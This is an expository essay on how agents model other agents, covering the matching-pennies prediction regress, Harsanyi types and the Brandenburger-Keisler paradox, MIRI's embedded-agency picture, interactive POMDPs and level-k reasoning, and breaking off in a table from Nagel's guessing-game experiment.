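# How agents represent models of other agents, and the embedded-agency problem

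## Modelling another agent from inside the same world

An agent whose success depends on what another agent does needs an internal model of that agent. The model may be a tally of past behaviour, a guess at what the other believes and wants, a copy of its program, or a representation of the physical machine or brain that makes its choices. Game theorists, logicians and philosophers have all studied such models, and they commonly call the modelled agent the opponent, a term that here covers friends as well as rivals. Modelling an opponent differs from predicting the weather or the planets because the opponent may also have a model, possibly of the agent modelling it.

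### Matching pennies and the regress

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which this causes trouble. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, A gets +1 and B gets −1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. With heads and tails coded as 0 and 1, *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) gives the first player's payoff as 1 − 2((u₁ + u₂) mod 2), where u₁ and u₂ are the two moves, and the second player's payoff as the negative of that. Each player would profit from knowing the other's move in advance.

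Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, follow the players' reasoning through a single round. In the ten rounds before it, B has alternated between tails and heads, ending on heads. A sees the pattern, expects tails and decides to play tails. But if B is a good predictor, she knows that A will play tails, so she plays heads and A's prediction fails. A could have foreseen this and switched to heads, which B could have foreseen in turn. A's prediction of B therefore contains B's prediction of A, which contains A's prediction of B, and nothing in the game sets a level at which to stop. Reasoning for longer would not help, because in each of the four combinations of heads and tails, one player would have done better to switch. If both players make definite predictions and act on them, at least one prediction must be wrong. *Embedded World-Models*,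 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI agents, points out that if two programs each run the other's code to see what it will do, neither run ever finishes.

Game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. A strategy gives the probability of each action after each history of observations, and a best response is a strategy that maximises expected payoff given one's beliefs about the opponent. Suppose that in matching pennies B plays heads with probability q. Then A expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is the best response if q is above one half, tails is if q is below it, and any strategy is if q is exactly one half. The same calculation works for B with the signs reversed. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Matching pennies has only one,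 in which both players choose heads with probability one half. Neither can then foresee the other's move, but as Foster and Young observe, each can correctly predict the other's strategy.

When q = ½, A is indifferent between heads and tails, so he has no reason of his own to toss a fair coin rather than always play heads. He must toss it only because B could otherwise exploit him. The equilibrium also assumes that the players' beliefs about each other are already correct, and does not explain how they could have reached those beliefs.

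### What the diagonal argument proves

The philosopher Michael Scriven used the regress in a claimed proof that some human behaviour is unpredictable. His paper *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) imagines a predictor and a chooser who cares more about falsifying the prediction than about anything else at stake. With n options, the chooser can use a randomising device to cut the predictor's chance of success to 1/n. He has a better method if he knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what it implies. If the information implies that he will take option m, he can derive the same prediction and make it false by taking another option. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

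Proofs like this are called diagonal arguments. They show that no prediction can be right about a system that does the opposite of what is predicted. The predictor can't fix this by working out the answer and then reversing it. As Lewis and Richardson explain in a footnote to *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, however many times the predictor reverses its answer, it arrives at some final prediction, and the chooser duplicates that prediction and does the opposite.

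Lewis and Richardson nevertheless reject Scriven's conclusion. The predictor's failure is significant only if he has enough computing time and memory to finish; if he runs out of time, it shows only that he was too slow. The avoider must also have enough to finish duplicating the predictor's calculation. But the amount each needs depends on how much computing the other does, and Scriven never shows that any pair of amounts would let both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor does not finish, he can only guess. The argument still shows that for every predictor there is some avoider who defeats him, but it does not establish Scriven's much stronger claim that one avoider defeats every predictor.

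A later theorem, in *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016), makes the symmetry between the two sides precise. The paper studies endlessly repeated matching pennies in which each player must choose, possibly at random, a program that always halts with an answer. For any random choice by the evader, the player who wants the pennies to differ, and any ε > 0, some finite list of programs includes the evader's program with probability at least 1 − ε. The copying player imitates the first program on the list and moves on to the next whenever it loses a round. If the evader's program is on the list, the copier loses only finitely many rounds before it settles on a program that behaves the same way. The evader can use the same method against any copier by reversing the output. Whoever can tailor a program to the other's choice can therefore win all but finitely many rounds, with probability as close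 to 1 as one likes, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. The usual half-and-half solution is unavailable because the players can't toss a coin every round. They can only choose among countably many programs, while an endless series of coin tosses has uncountably many possible outcomes.

In all of these results, the avoider needs access to the prediction or to the program that produces it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) illustrates this with Alice and Bob. Self-reference may prevent Bob from knowing a correct prediction of his own behaviour, but it cannot prevent Alice from having one, since she can seal it in an envelope that Bob opens after the event. Scriven had considered secret predictions and answered that a well-informed Bob does not need to open the envelope, because he can redo Alice's calculation. Both points seem right. The diagonal argument rules out correct predictions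 about someone who learns the prediction before acting, by being told it or by calculating it, and who is able and determined to defy it. Whether Bob learns it in time depends on what he can see and how fast he can compute.

### Three ways to represent an opponent

B's ten moves in Foster and Young's example, five tails and five heads in strict alternation, support quite different models of B.

A can model B as a frequency of actions, like a coin that lands heads half the time. Game theorists call the corresponding learning rule fictitious play: each player forecasts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of past moves and plays a best response. In matching pennies, the long-run averages of two such players converge to the Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young warn, however, that the players may never learn to predict each other, even though an observer who counted their moves would see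 the regularity. A frequency model takes little computation, and it starts no regress because it doesn't represent B as predicting A. For the same reason, it leaves out the obvious fact that B is trying to predict A.

An abstract description treats B as a mathematical object. This may be a type (game theory's term for a player's private information, such as her payoffs), a strategy ("play the opposite of your own last move"), or a program that computes a strategy. Such a description can capture the alternation. It can also include B's model of A, which brings back the regress.

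Finally, A can treat B as a physical system with a size, a speed and a location. It then matters whether B can finish her calculation before the pennies are turned, whether she can see A's hand, and whether there is a second machine just like her in the next room. Lewis and Richardson already treat agents this way in their objection to Scriven. Their list of limits on calculation includes memory, deadlines and "eventual discouragement, fatigue, or death".

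Most of the theory works with abstract descriptions and handles uncertainty about them in the Bayesian way. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Updating multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose A starts out assigning a 90% probability to B tossing a fair coin and 10% to B alternating, starting with tails. B's first ten moves then follow the alternating pattern. A fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing those moves, while the alternating rule was certain to produce them. Comparing 0.1 with 0.9/1,024 gives A odds of about 114 to 1 in favour of alternation, so his best response is tails. If his prior had given alternation zero probability, no amount of evidence could have raised it, which is why the choice of opponents to include in a prior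 matters so much.

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. The standard example of mixed interests is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs usual since Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

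In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A player who takes the opponent's move as fixed has no need to predict it. Prediction matters once the opponent's move depends on a forecast of the player's own. The post *Timeless Decision Theory* describes two agents who can predict each other accurately. Each wants to cooperate only if the other will cooperate if and only if it predicts cooperation. Each agent's condition refers to the other's, so the regress reappears. In matching pennies, no pair of definite moves was consistent with both players' reasoning, whereas two agents who simply match the move they predict could consistently both cooperate or both defect. The matching rule alone does not determine which.

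### Alexei and Emmy

AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, takes the Bayesian approach about as far as it can go. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. Each program's prior weight halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler worlds get more weight. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with its history, considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves as a standard for learning and acting well without limits on computation.

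AIXI is also the standard example of a dualistic agent, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might turn out to be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same comparison, noting that nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player's policy.

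AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI meets another, the true environment is missing from its hypotheses, so theorems that assume it is there no longer apply. According to MIRI, AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in such cases, because its accumulated loss relative to that predictor has a fixed limit set by the predictor's prior weight. The known results on how well it acts, however, do require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. In matching pennies, a maximiser with a definite preference also makes a definite move, and *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, which tests an AIXI-style learner in repeated games, notes that an adversary can potentially exploit deterministic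 play.

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she acts on. They give such an agent four properties: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to those of its environment. Self-improvement mainly raises the question of whether an agent can trust its own successors. The other properties change what it means to model an opponent.

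An exact model takes up space, so an agent's size limits what it can model. An agent that modelled its whole world in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and MIRI writes that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Similarly, if agent A stores a full, uncompressed copy of agent B and anything else, A must be larger than B, so B cannot also store such a copy of A. Compression loosens this limit because a short program can specify a very large system. MIRI allows that a small agent might even know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows. Such an agent is limited by computation, so it can know an opponent's exact code and still be unsure what the opponent will do.

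Emmy and her opponent run on the same physics, so any predictive power she assumes for herself she must also assume for the opponent. She therefore can't have the superiority that AIXI has over everything it models. The usual solution in computability theory is to add an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, but this produces a hierarchy in which each kind of machine can answer questions about the kinds below it and never about its own. Reflective oracles are an attempt to avoid this hierarchy by randomising where a definite answer would be contradictory. Nash equilibrium also treats the players as equals, though in MIRI's view game theory manages this only by making agents a special part of the world.

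An embedded agent has no fixed inputs and outputs, which is the main reason the picture of two players across a table fits it poorly. Alexei's thoughts stay in his head until he presses a button, whereas Emmy's are events in the world that something else might detect or reconstruct. In MIRI's example, a cartographer maps a road while its builders look at each map and lay the road so as to make that map wrong. The map is part of the world it describes, so changing the map changes the road. Alice's envelope physically closes one channel of information to Bob, and it works only as long as he has no other.

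A large enough world may also contain copies of Emmy. Suppose she plays the prisoner's dilemma against a machine with the same source code and the same experiences, and neither uses any randomness. Both will make the same move, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each, and the payoffs of 5 and 0 cannot occur. Yet in the table, defecting still has the higher payoff against either move the copy might make. In Demski and Garrabrant's account, whether Emmy should reason as if she were choosing for both machines is contentious and depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

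## Beliefs about beliefs, infinite and finite

For Bayesian players, the regress in matching pennies is a hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Game theorists have represented the whole hierarchy as a single mathematical object and have also tried cutting it off after a few levels.

### Types

The hierarchy became a practical problem in games of incomplete information, where players are unsure of the rules, such as one another's payoffs. The unknown facts are called the state of nature. A's first-order belief is a probability distribution over states of nature. His second-order belief covers states of nature together with B's first-order beliefs, his third-order belief also covers B's second-order beliefs, and so on without end. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* explains that a single Bayesian agent can compute expectations from one probability measure over one space, whereas an infinite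 sequence of beliefs over ever larger spaces is much harder to work with. This difficulty held back the analysis of such games for a long time.

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi introduced a shortcut that gives each player a set of possible types. Each type of player A has a probability distribution over the states of nature and B's types, and each type of player B has one over the states of nature and A's types. The definition is circular, but this is harmless because a type is only a label in a table. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Siniscalchi (2007) attributes the method's strength to how easily it represents Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs about Ann's beliefs, and so on.

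Suppose that in matching pennies B may be an ordinary opponent, who gains when the pennies differ, or a friendly one, who gains when they match. She knows which she is, but A does not. With two types for each player, a complete description might look like this:

| Type | Belief about the other player |
|---|---|
| A1 | 90% B1 (ordinary), 10% B2 (friendly) |
| A2 | 50% B1, 50% B2 |
| B1 | 80% A1, 20% A2 |
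| B2 | 50% A1, 50% A2 |

If A is of type A1, he is 90% sure that B is ordinary. He is also 90% sure that she is of type B1, in which case she is 80% sure that he is 90% sure that she is ordinary. This gives A a third-order belief, and further passes through the table give his beliefs at every higher level. Four rows therefore determine an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, so a small type space does not limit how many levels of belief an agent has.

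A modeller who writes down four types excludes every hierarchy that the table does not generate. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, removed this limitation by constructing, from a given set of states of nature, what game theorists now call the universal type space, which has a type for every coherent hierarchy. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree. For example, if A is 90% sure at the first level that B is ordinary, his second-level probabilities for the cases in which she is ordinary must also add up to 90%. In the universal space, A's types correspond one to one with the probability distributions over states of nature and B's types. In symbols, T_A ≅ Δ(S × T_B), where S is the set of states of nature and Δ means "all probability distributions over", and the same holds with A and B exchanged. Mertens and Zamir also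 proved that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind.

The construction assumes that players' beliefs are coherent and that players take one another's coherence for granted at every level. It also restricts the spaces involved. Mertens and Zamir worked with compact spaces, and Heifetz, in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, extended the result to the much wider class of Hausdorff spaces, provided that beliefs are regular Borel probability measures. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because no universal type space exists if every subset of the spaces must have a probability. Finally, the construction assumes that every player has beliefs at every level. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends Harsanyi's method to players who stop at some finite depth, and proves that there is then no universal type space that contains all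 the others.

A type is an abstract description of what a player believes. It leaves out how she arrived at those beliefs, how long that took and where she stores them.

### The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

According to Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), modern work on how players reason about one another's strategies usually assumes a complete type structure, one that contains all possible beliefs. Whether such a structure can exist depends on what counts as a possible belief.

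Forget probabilities for a moment, and let a belief be just the set of the other player's states that one considers possible. Suppose Bob has two states. They form three nonempty sets, so Ann needs at least three states if she is to be able to hold each of these beliefs. Her three states form seven nonempty sets, so Bob needs at least seven states, so Ann needs at least 127, and neither player ever catches up. Infinitely many states would not help, because by Cantor's theorem any set has more subsets than members. A modeller can get round the counting problem by asking only for beliefs that some language can express. A language with countably many formulas picks out only countably many sets, and countably many states might be enough for those. In 2006 Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, showed that a contradiction arises all the same. Its informal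 version is a single sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

An agent's assumption, in this sense, is its strongest belief, the one from which all its other beliefs follow. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, shows the contradiction by asking whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Suppose she does. She thinks Bob assumes that she believes this, so she thinks his assumption is right, and therefore does not believe that it is wrong. Suppose instead that she does not. Then she believes that his assumption is right, so it is right that she believes it to be wrong, which contradicts the supposition. The second case overlooks the possibility that Ann might have no view about whether Bob is right, but the formal version does not depend on that step.

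A belief model consists of a set of states for Ann and a set of states for Bob. In every state, a player considers at least one of the other's states possible, and each player has at least one state in which he or she rules out one of the other's states. Ann in state x *believes* a set Y of Bob's states if every state she considers possible is in Y. She *assumes* Y if the states she considers possible are exactly the members of Y. The model is *complete* for a language if, for every nonempty set of one player's states that a formula of the language defines, the other player has a state in which he or she assumes that set.

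The statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" corresponds formally to a set D of Ann's states. A state x belongs to D if Bob rules out x in each of his states y that Ann, in x, considers possible. If P_a(x, y) means that Ann in x considers y possible, and P_b(y, x) means that Bob in y considers x possible, then x belongs to D when P_a(x, y) implies not P_b(y, x) for all y.

Suppose that in some state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then she considers at least one of Bob's states y possible, and in every such y Bob considers exactly the states in D possible. If x₀ is in D, then by the definition of D Bob rules out x₀ in y, although he considers every member of D possible. If x₀ is not in D, then Ann considers possible some y in which Bob considers x₀ possible, although he considers nothing outside D possible. Both cases are contradictory, so no such state x₀ exists.

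A complete model would have to contain a state x₀, which cannot exist. If D has any members, then by completeness Bob has a state in which he assumes D. The set of all such states is nonempty and definable, so Ann has a state in which she assumes that set. She therefore also believes it, which makes her state x₀.

It remains to show that D has members. Let E be the set of Bob's states in which he rules out nothing, F the set of Ann's states in which she believes E, and G the set of Bob's states in which he believes F. By completeness, all three are nonempty, and Ann has a state x in which she assumes G. Bob rules out something in at least one state, so E does not contain all of his states. Ann therefore does not believe E in the state where she considers all of Bob's states possible, so F does not contain all of hers. Bob has a state y in which he assumes F. This state is in G, but it is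 not in E, because in y he rules out Ann's states outside F. In x, Ann considers y possible, so she does not believe E, and x is not in F. In every state in G, Bob rules out all of Ann's states outside F, including x, so x is in D.

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for a language that contains D and a few other formulas used in the proof. It follows that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which has "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", along with symbols for what each player considers possible. They say that every such model has a "hole". On their interpretation, if the players have the analyst's tools, there are statements that they can think about but cannot assume. This does not conflict with Mertens and Zamir's result, because their space is complete with respect to probability measures on a restricted family of events,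 and first-order formulas can define sets that no measure in the space singles out as exactly what a player considers possible.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, worked out which parts of logic the paradox needs. Let q(x) mean that Ann in x considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. Their basic lemma is that, for any property p of Ann's states, if she believes in state x₀ that Bob assumes p, then p(x₀) is true exactly when q(x₀) is. The proof is the two-case argument above and uses only "and" and "there is". Let p(x) be O(q(x)), where O is any operator on truth values. Then q(x₀) is true exactly when O(q(x₀)) is, so O has a fixed point, a truth value that it leaves unchanged. Choosing negation for O gives the paradox, because negation has no fixed point and "not q" is the same as D. The lemma is a two-person version of the diagonal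 argument behind Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox. Abramsky and Zvesper extend it to chains of any length, in which the first player believes that the second believes, and so on, that the last one assumes something.

A modeller can therefore avoid the contradiction by removing negation from the language. Every definable operator is then monotone, meaning that its output never changes from true to false when its input changes from false to true, and monotone operators have fixed points. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model that is complete for a language without negation that keeps "and", "or", both quantifiers, believing and assuming. Abramsky and Zvesper obtain further complete models by restricting the sets that a player can assume, for example to those smaller than a certain very large infinite number or to those closed in a suitable topology. The drawback is that players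 can no longer assume that the other's assumption is wrong, which is what a player in matching pennies would most want to assume.

Adding to the language cannot remove the contradiction, because it only adds sets that some player has to be able to assume. Avoiding self-reference doesn't remove it either. Karimi imagines an infinite series of Ann and Bob pairs in which each Ann believes that her Bob assumes something about all the later pairs and nothing about their own, and the contradiction still arises. He also reports work by Başkent in which it remains in a set theory that allows sets to contain themselves and in logics that tolerate contradictions.

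Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox with G. E. Moore's puzzle. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" can be true, but a person cannot believe it if her beliefs are consistent and she believes that she has the beliefs she has. "Bob assumes D" can likewise be true without Ann being able to believe it, but here consistency alone rules out the belief. If Ann had poor insight into her own mind, she could believe Moore's sentence but still not the Brandenburger-Keisler one. Yamada traces this difficulty to Russell-style diagonalisation.

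### Models that stop at a finite depth

Computation is another reason to give up the full hierarchy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) point out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that many types correspond to no computable model, because there are uncountably many types but only countably many programs. Their interactive POMDP is probably the most fully developed account of an agent that models others explicitly and still has a finite calculation to do.

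The starting point is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The world is in some state s. The agent has a probability distribution over states, which it revises after each action and observation, and it chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. A POMDP can include another agent only as noise in how the world changes. The noise has a fixed rate, so the first agent can never learn anything about its source.

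Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi replace the states with *interactive states*, which are pairs (s, m) of a physical state s and a model m of the opponent. A model has three parts: the opponent's history of observations, a computable function from such histories to probabilities of actions, and a description of how the environment produces her observations. *Subintentional* models are simple rules that attribute no goals or beliefs to the opponent. Examples are a rule that makes all her actions equally likely, fictitious play, and a finite-state machine. *Intentional* models describe her as a rational agent with her own beliefs, preferences, available actions and senses. They are equivalent to Harsanyi's types, and since the opponent's beliefs may cover models of the first agent, they can again contain beliefs about beliefs.

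Let a be A's latest action and o what he has just observed, and let c and r be B's action and observation, neither of which A necessarily sees. His new belief is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(c | m) · T(s′ | s, a, c) · O(o | s′, a, c) · R(r | s′, a, c) · [m becomes m′]

where the sum runs over all s, m, c and r. A starts from each interactive state he thought possible. He uses the model to work out how likely B was to do c, then how likely the two actions were to bring about s′, and how likely he was to observe o in that case. Then he considers each observation r that B might have made and updates the model accordingly. The bracket equals 1 if that update turns m into m′ and 0 if it does not. For an intentional model, updating m means carrying out B's own Bayesian revision on her behalf, including any revision that she carries out on A's behalf.

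The formula depends on two assumptions. Under *model non-manipulability*, no agent's actions directly change another agent's model, so A can alter B's beliefs only by doing something that B may observe. Under *model non-observability*, no agent can directly observe another's model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi intend the assumptions to express autonomy and to exclude what they call direct "mind control". The assumptions are a little less strict than they sound, since the physical state may include things that affect how well B can see. Still, they keep agents separate from one another in the way that a dualistic agent is separate from the world. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy lacks this protection, because the memory that holds her model of an opponent is part of the world, and the opponent may be able to read or overwrite it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also mention that processor speed and memory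 affect what an agent does, and that including them in a "complete" type would make it more complex, but their definition omits both.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's test case is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 and listening costs 1. A growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. On the last turn, opening a door is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. An agent playing alone and starting from even odds would be 97% sure after two growls from the left. With a second agent present, the tiger is randomly placed again whenever either agent opens a door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Suppose the first agent thinks the other opens each door with probability 10% on any turn, the noise rate Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use. If it treated the other agent as unseen noise,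 it would be 95% sure after two growls from the left and would open the door on the right. But doors in this version creak when they open, and an agent hears correctly 90% of the time whether a door has creaked and which one. If the agent hears no creak with the second growl, Bayes' rule gives 97%. If it hears a creak, the result is 89.6%, just below the 90% threshold, and the agent does better to listen again.

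To keep the calculation finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build models from the bottom up. Chen and Vasal (2020) describe the levels in *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs*. A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical state alone and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and the opponent's possible level-0 and subintentional models. At each further level, the agent considers every model of the opponent from the levels below, so the nesting always ends.

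The amount of computation grows quickly with nesting depth. If there are at most M models at each level, solving the problem at depth l means solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level and a depth of three, that is about a thousand POMDPs. Solving each one is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps and undecidable over an infinite number. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) approximates the beliefs with random samples, so more of the computation goes to the likelier models. But the method draws the same number of samples at each level, so the total still grows exponentially with depth.

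Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions for Interacting with Self-Interested Agents*, make the growth linear by assuming that both agents see the full state of the world. The modeller then has no uncertainty of the opponent's about the state to track, so it needs only one strategy per player at each level. When the modeller cannot see everything, they let it reason about the world with uncertainty but predict the opponent as if she had none. They prove that, at the bottom level of reasoning, this simplification makes little difference to how the opponent values her options if her senses and actions are accurate, but the guarantee does not extend to poor senses.

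### Three heads in a row

In repeated matching pennies there is no hidden physical state, so A's interactive states are just his models of B. Suppose he has two, both subintentional: "always heads" and "random", with prior probability one half each. B then plays heads three times. The probability of this is 1 if she always plays heads and 1/8 if she is random. The weight on "always heads" becomes

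(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅛) = 8/9,

and the predicted probability of heads on the next round is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × ½ = 17/18. A wants to match, so he plays heads, and he expects to gain 2 × 17/18 − 1 = 8/9 of a point. A single tail would reduce the weight on "always heads" to zero for good.

In both models, B ignores A's moves. In a third, intentional model, she keeps a tally of them, expects A to play whichever side he has played more often, and plays the opposite. Suppose A played tails in all three rounds and B opened with heads. The tally-keeper would also have played heads three times, so those rounds can't distinguish her from the B who always plays heads. If A now switches to heads, he wins against both of them for a while. Once his heads outnumber his tails, the tally-keeper switches to tails and he starts to lose. A can find out which opponent he faces only by playing in a way that makes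 them behave differently, and if he faces the tally-keeper, that changes what she will do next. Non-manipulability still holds, because A has changed her beliefs only by letting her see his penny.

### Raising the depth

The effect of nesting depth is easier to see in a simplified scheme that game theorists call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule without thinking about the opponent. A level-k player, for any k from 1 upwards, plays a best response to a level-(k − 1) opponent. Suppose that in matching pennies the level-0 rule is to play heads. A copies whatever he expects from B, and B does the opposite of whatever she expects from A:

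| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wants a match) | H | H | T | T | H | H | T | T |
| B (wants a mismatch) | H | T | T | H | H | T | T | H |

At level k, A copies B at level k − 1, who does the opposite of A at level k − 2. Adding two levels of reasoning therefore reverses A's move. The moves repeat every four levels and never settle, so A has no reason to trust level 1,002 over level 1,000, which gives the opposite move.

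Greater depth does not bring steady gains either. Either player wins by being exactly one level above the other. But when A is at level 2 and B is at level 0, A wrongly assumes that B has reasoned one step, so he plays tails against her heads and loses to a player who does no reasoning.

Critics can object that the whole table depends on an arbitrary choice of level-0 rule. If level-0 players choose tails instead, every entry is reversed. If they toss a fair coin, every move is a best response at level 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, like Hoang and Low, assume that a modelled agent chooses with equal probability among equally good moves, so every level tosses a fair coin. The recursion then gives the Nash equilibrium, but only because the level-0 coin is exactly fair. If level-0 players choose heads 51% of the time, the full cycle returns from level 1 on.

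How much this matters depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, players at level 1 and above defect whatever level 0 does, so the starting point doesn't matter. When the opponents are people, experiments can supply a plausible level 0 and a typical depth. Matching pennies between two capable reasoners is the hard case, because each has reason to move away from any starting point the other can guess.

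One reply is to stop assuming that the opponent reasons at a single level. Hoang and Low borrow from the cognitive hierarchy model of games, in which a level-k player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In their version the player gives each lower level a probability p(i), with equal probabilities if he has no better information. In matching pennies, with equal probabilities and level 0 playing heads, A's best move is heads at level 1, either move at level 2, tails from level 3 to level 8, either again at level 9 and heads at level 10. The runs get longer, but the moves still don't settle. The calculation is identical to fictitious play, with levels in place of rounds, because at each step the player responds to the average of all earlier moves. The averages approach one half, so a very deep player's forecast approaches the equilibrium strategy, but his own move is still definite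 at most levels and keeps switching.

With unequal weights, the moves can stop changing from one level to the next. Suppose each level gets half the weight of the one below it. Level 0 then outweighs all the other levels combined, so A plays heads at every level. B expects heads and plays tails at every level above 0, so A loses to every B above level 0. The moves are stable because most of the weight goes to the opponent who reasons least, and anyone who knows the weights can exploit this.

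The other objection is that an agent of depth l considers only opponents of depth l − 1 or less, so its hypotheses leave out any opponent of its own depth. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that their agents are "always only boundedly optimal" and may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. They relate this limit to the same kind of self-reference that produces the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox. In the table, when both players are at level 1, A expects heads from B and she plays tails. When both are at level 2, he predicts her correctly, but she expects heads from him and he plays tails. Whenever both are at the same level, from 1 on, exactly one of them is wrong, as Foster and Young's argument implies for players who make definite predictions and act on them.

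An opponent outside the model may still behave like one inside it. In this game, B plays the same way at level 4 as at level 0, so A can predict her perfectly while being mistaken about how she thinks. More generally, a simple subintentional model may match a deep reasoner's behaviour throughout the game. This makes the objection less damaging, but such a match is luck unless something guarantees it, and there is less reason to expect one against an opponent who adapts.

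A might also learn B's level instead of assuming it. Hoang and Low suggest learning the probabilities p(i) as future work. If B's level is fixed, this is almost trivial in matching pennies. If she plays heads once, A can infer that she is at level 0, 3, 4 or 7, or a higher level where the table gives heads. All of these call for the same reply, so A wins from the second round on. But B might be learning A's level at the same time and always trying to play one level above it. She then has no fixed level, and her strategy is not on A's list. To predict her, he would need hypotheses about opponents who learn levels, and she would need the same about him. Whether both could have such hypotheses is a question about what game theorists call a grain of truth.

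## What people and trained networks have been found to represent

Real predictors have to stop the regress somewhere, and experimenters have looked for where people and artificial neural networks stop. Their results include three kinds of finding that are easy to confuse. Suppose A keeps winning at matching pennies. His moves may *fit* the hypothesis that he models B, because a player who did would have made the same moves. An observer may be able to *decode* from a brain scan what A expects B to do. Or someone may *intervene*, altering A's brain to carry the opposite expectation, and see him switch from heads to tails.

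Only the intervention shows that A uses the expectation to choose his move. A good fit is possible even if A has no model of B. If B always plays heads, for example, A loses at most one round by repeating a move after a win and switching after a loss. Decoding can also mislead, because a brain may carry information it never uses. The scan might pick up only A's memory of B's last moves, and the observer, rather than A, would be using that memory to predict the next one.

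### How many steps people take

Matching pennies is a poor game for measuring how deeply people reason, because levels 0, 3, 4 and 7 all give B the same move. Experimenters prefer a number-guessing game in which each level has a different move. It is called the beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to p times the average wins. If p is 2/3, nobody should pick more than 67, because the average cannot exceed 100. If nobody picks more than 67, nobody should pick more than about 44, and so on down to 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium. A player who instead expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, will choose 33 after one step of reasoning, 22 after two, and 50pⁿ after n.

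Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with 166 people in ten groups of 15 to 18. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 marks (about $13) per round. The first round went as follows:

| p | Players | One step | Two steps | Average guess | Winning target | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 0 |
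| 4/3 | 51 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 0 or 100 |

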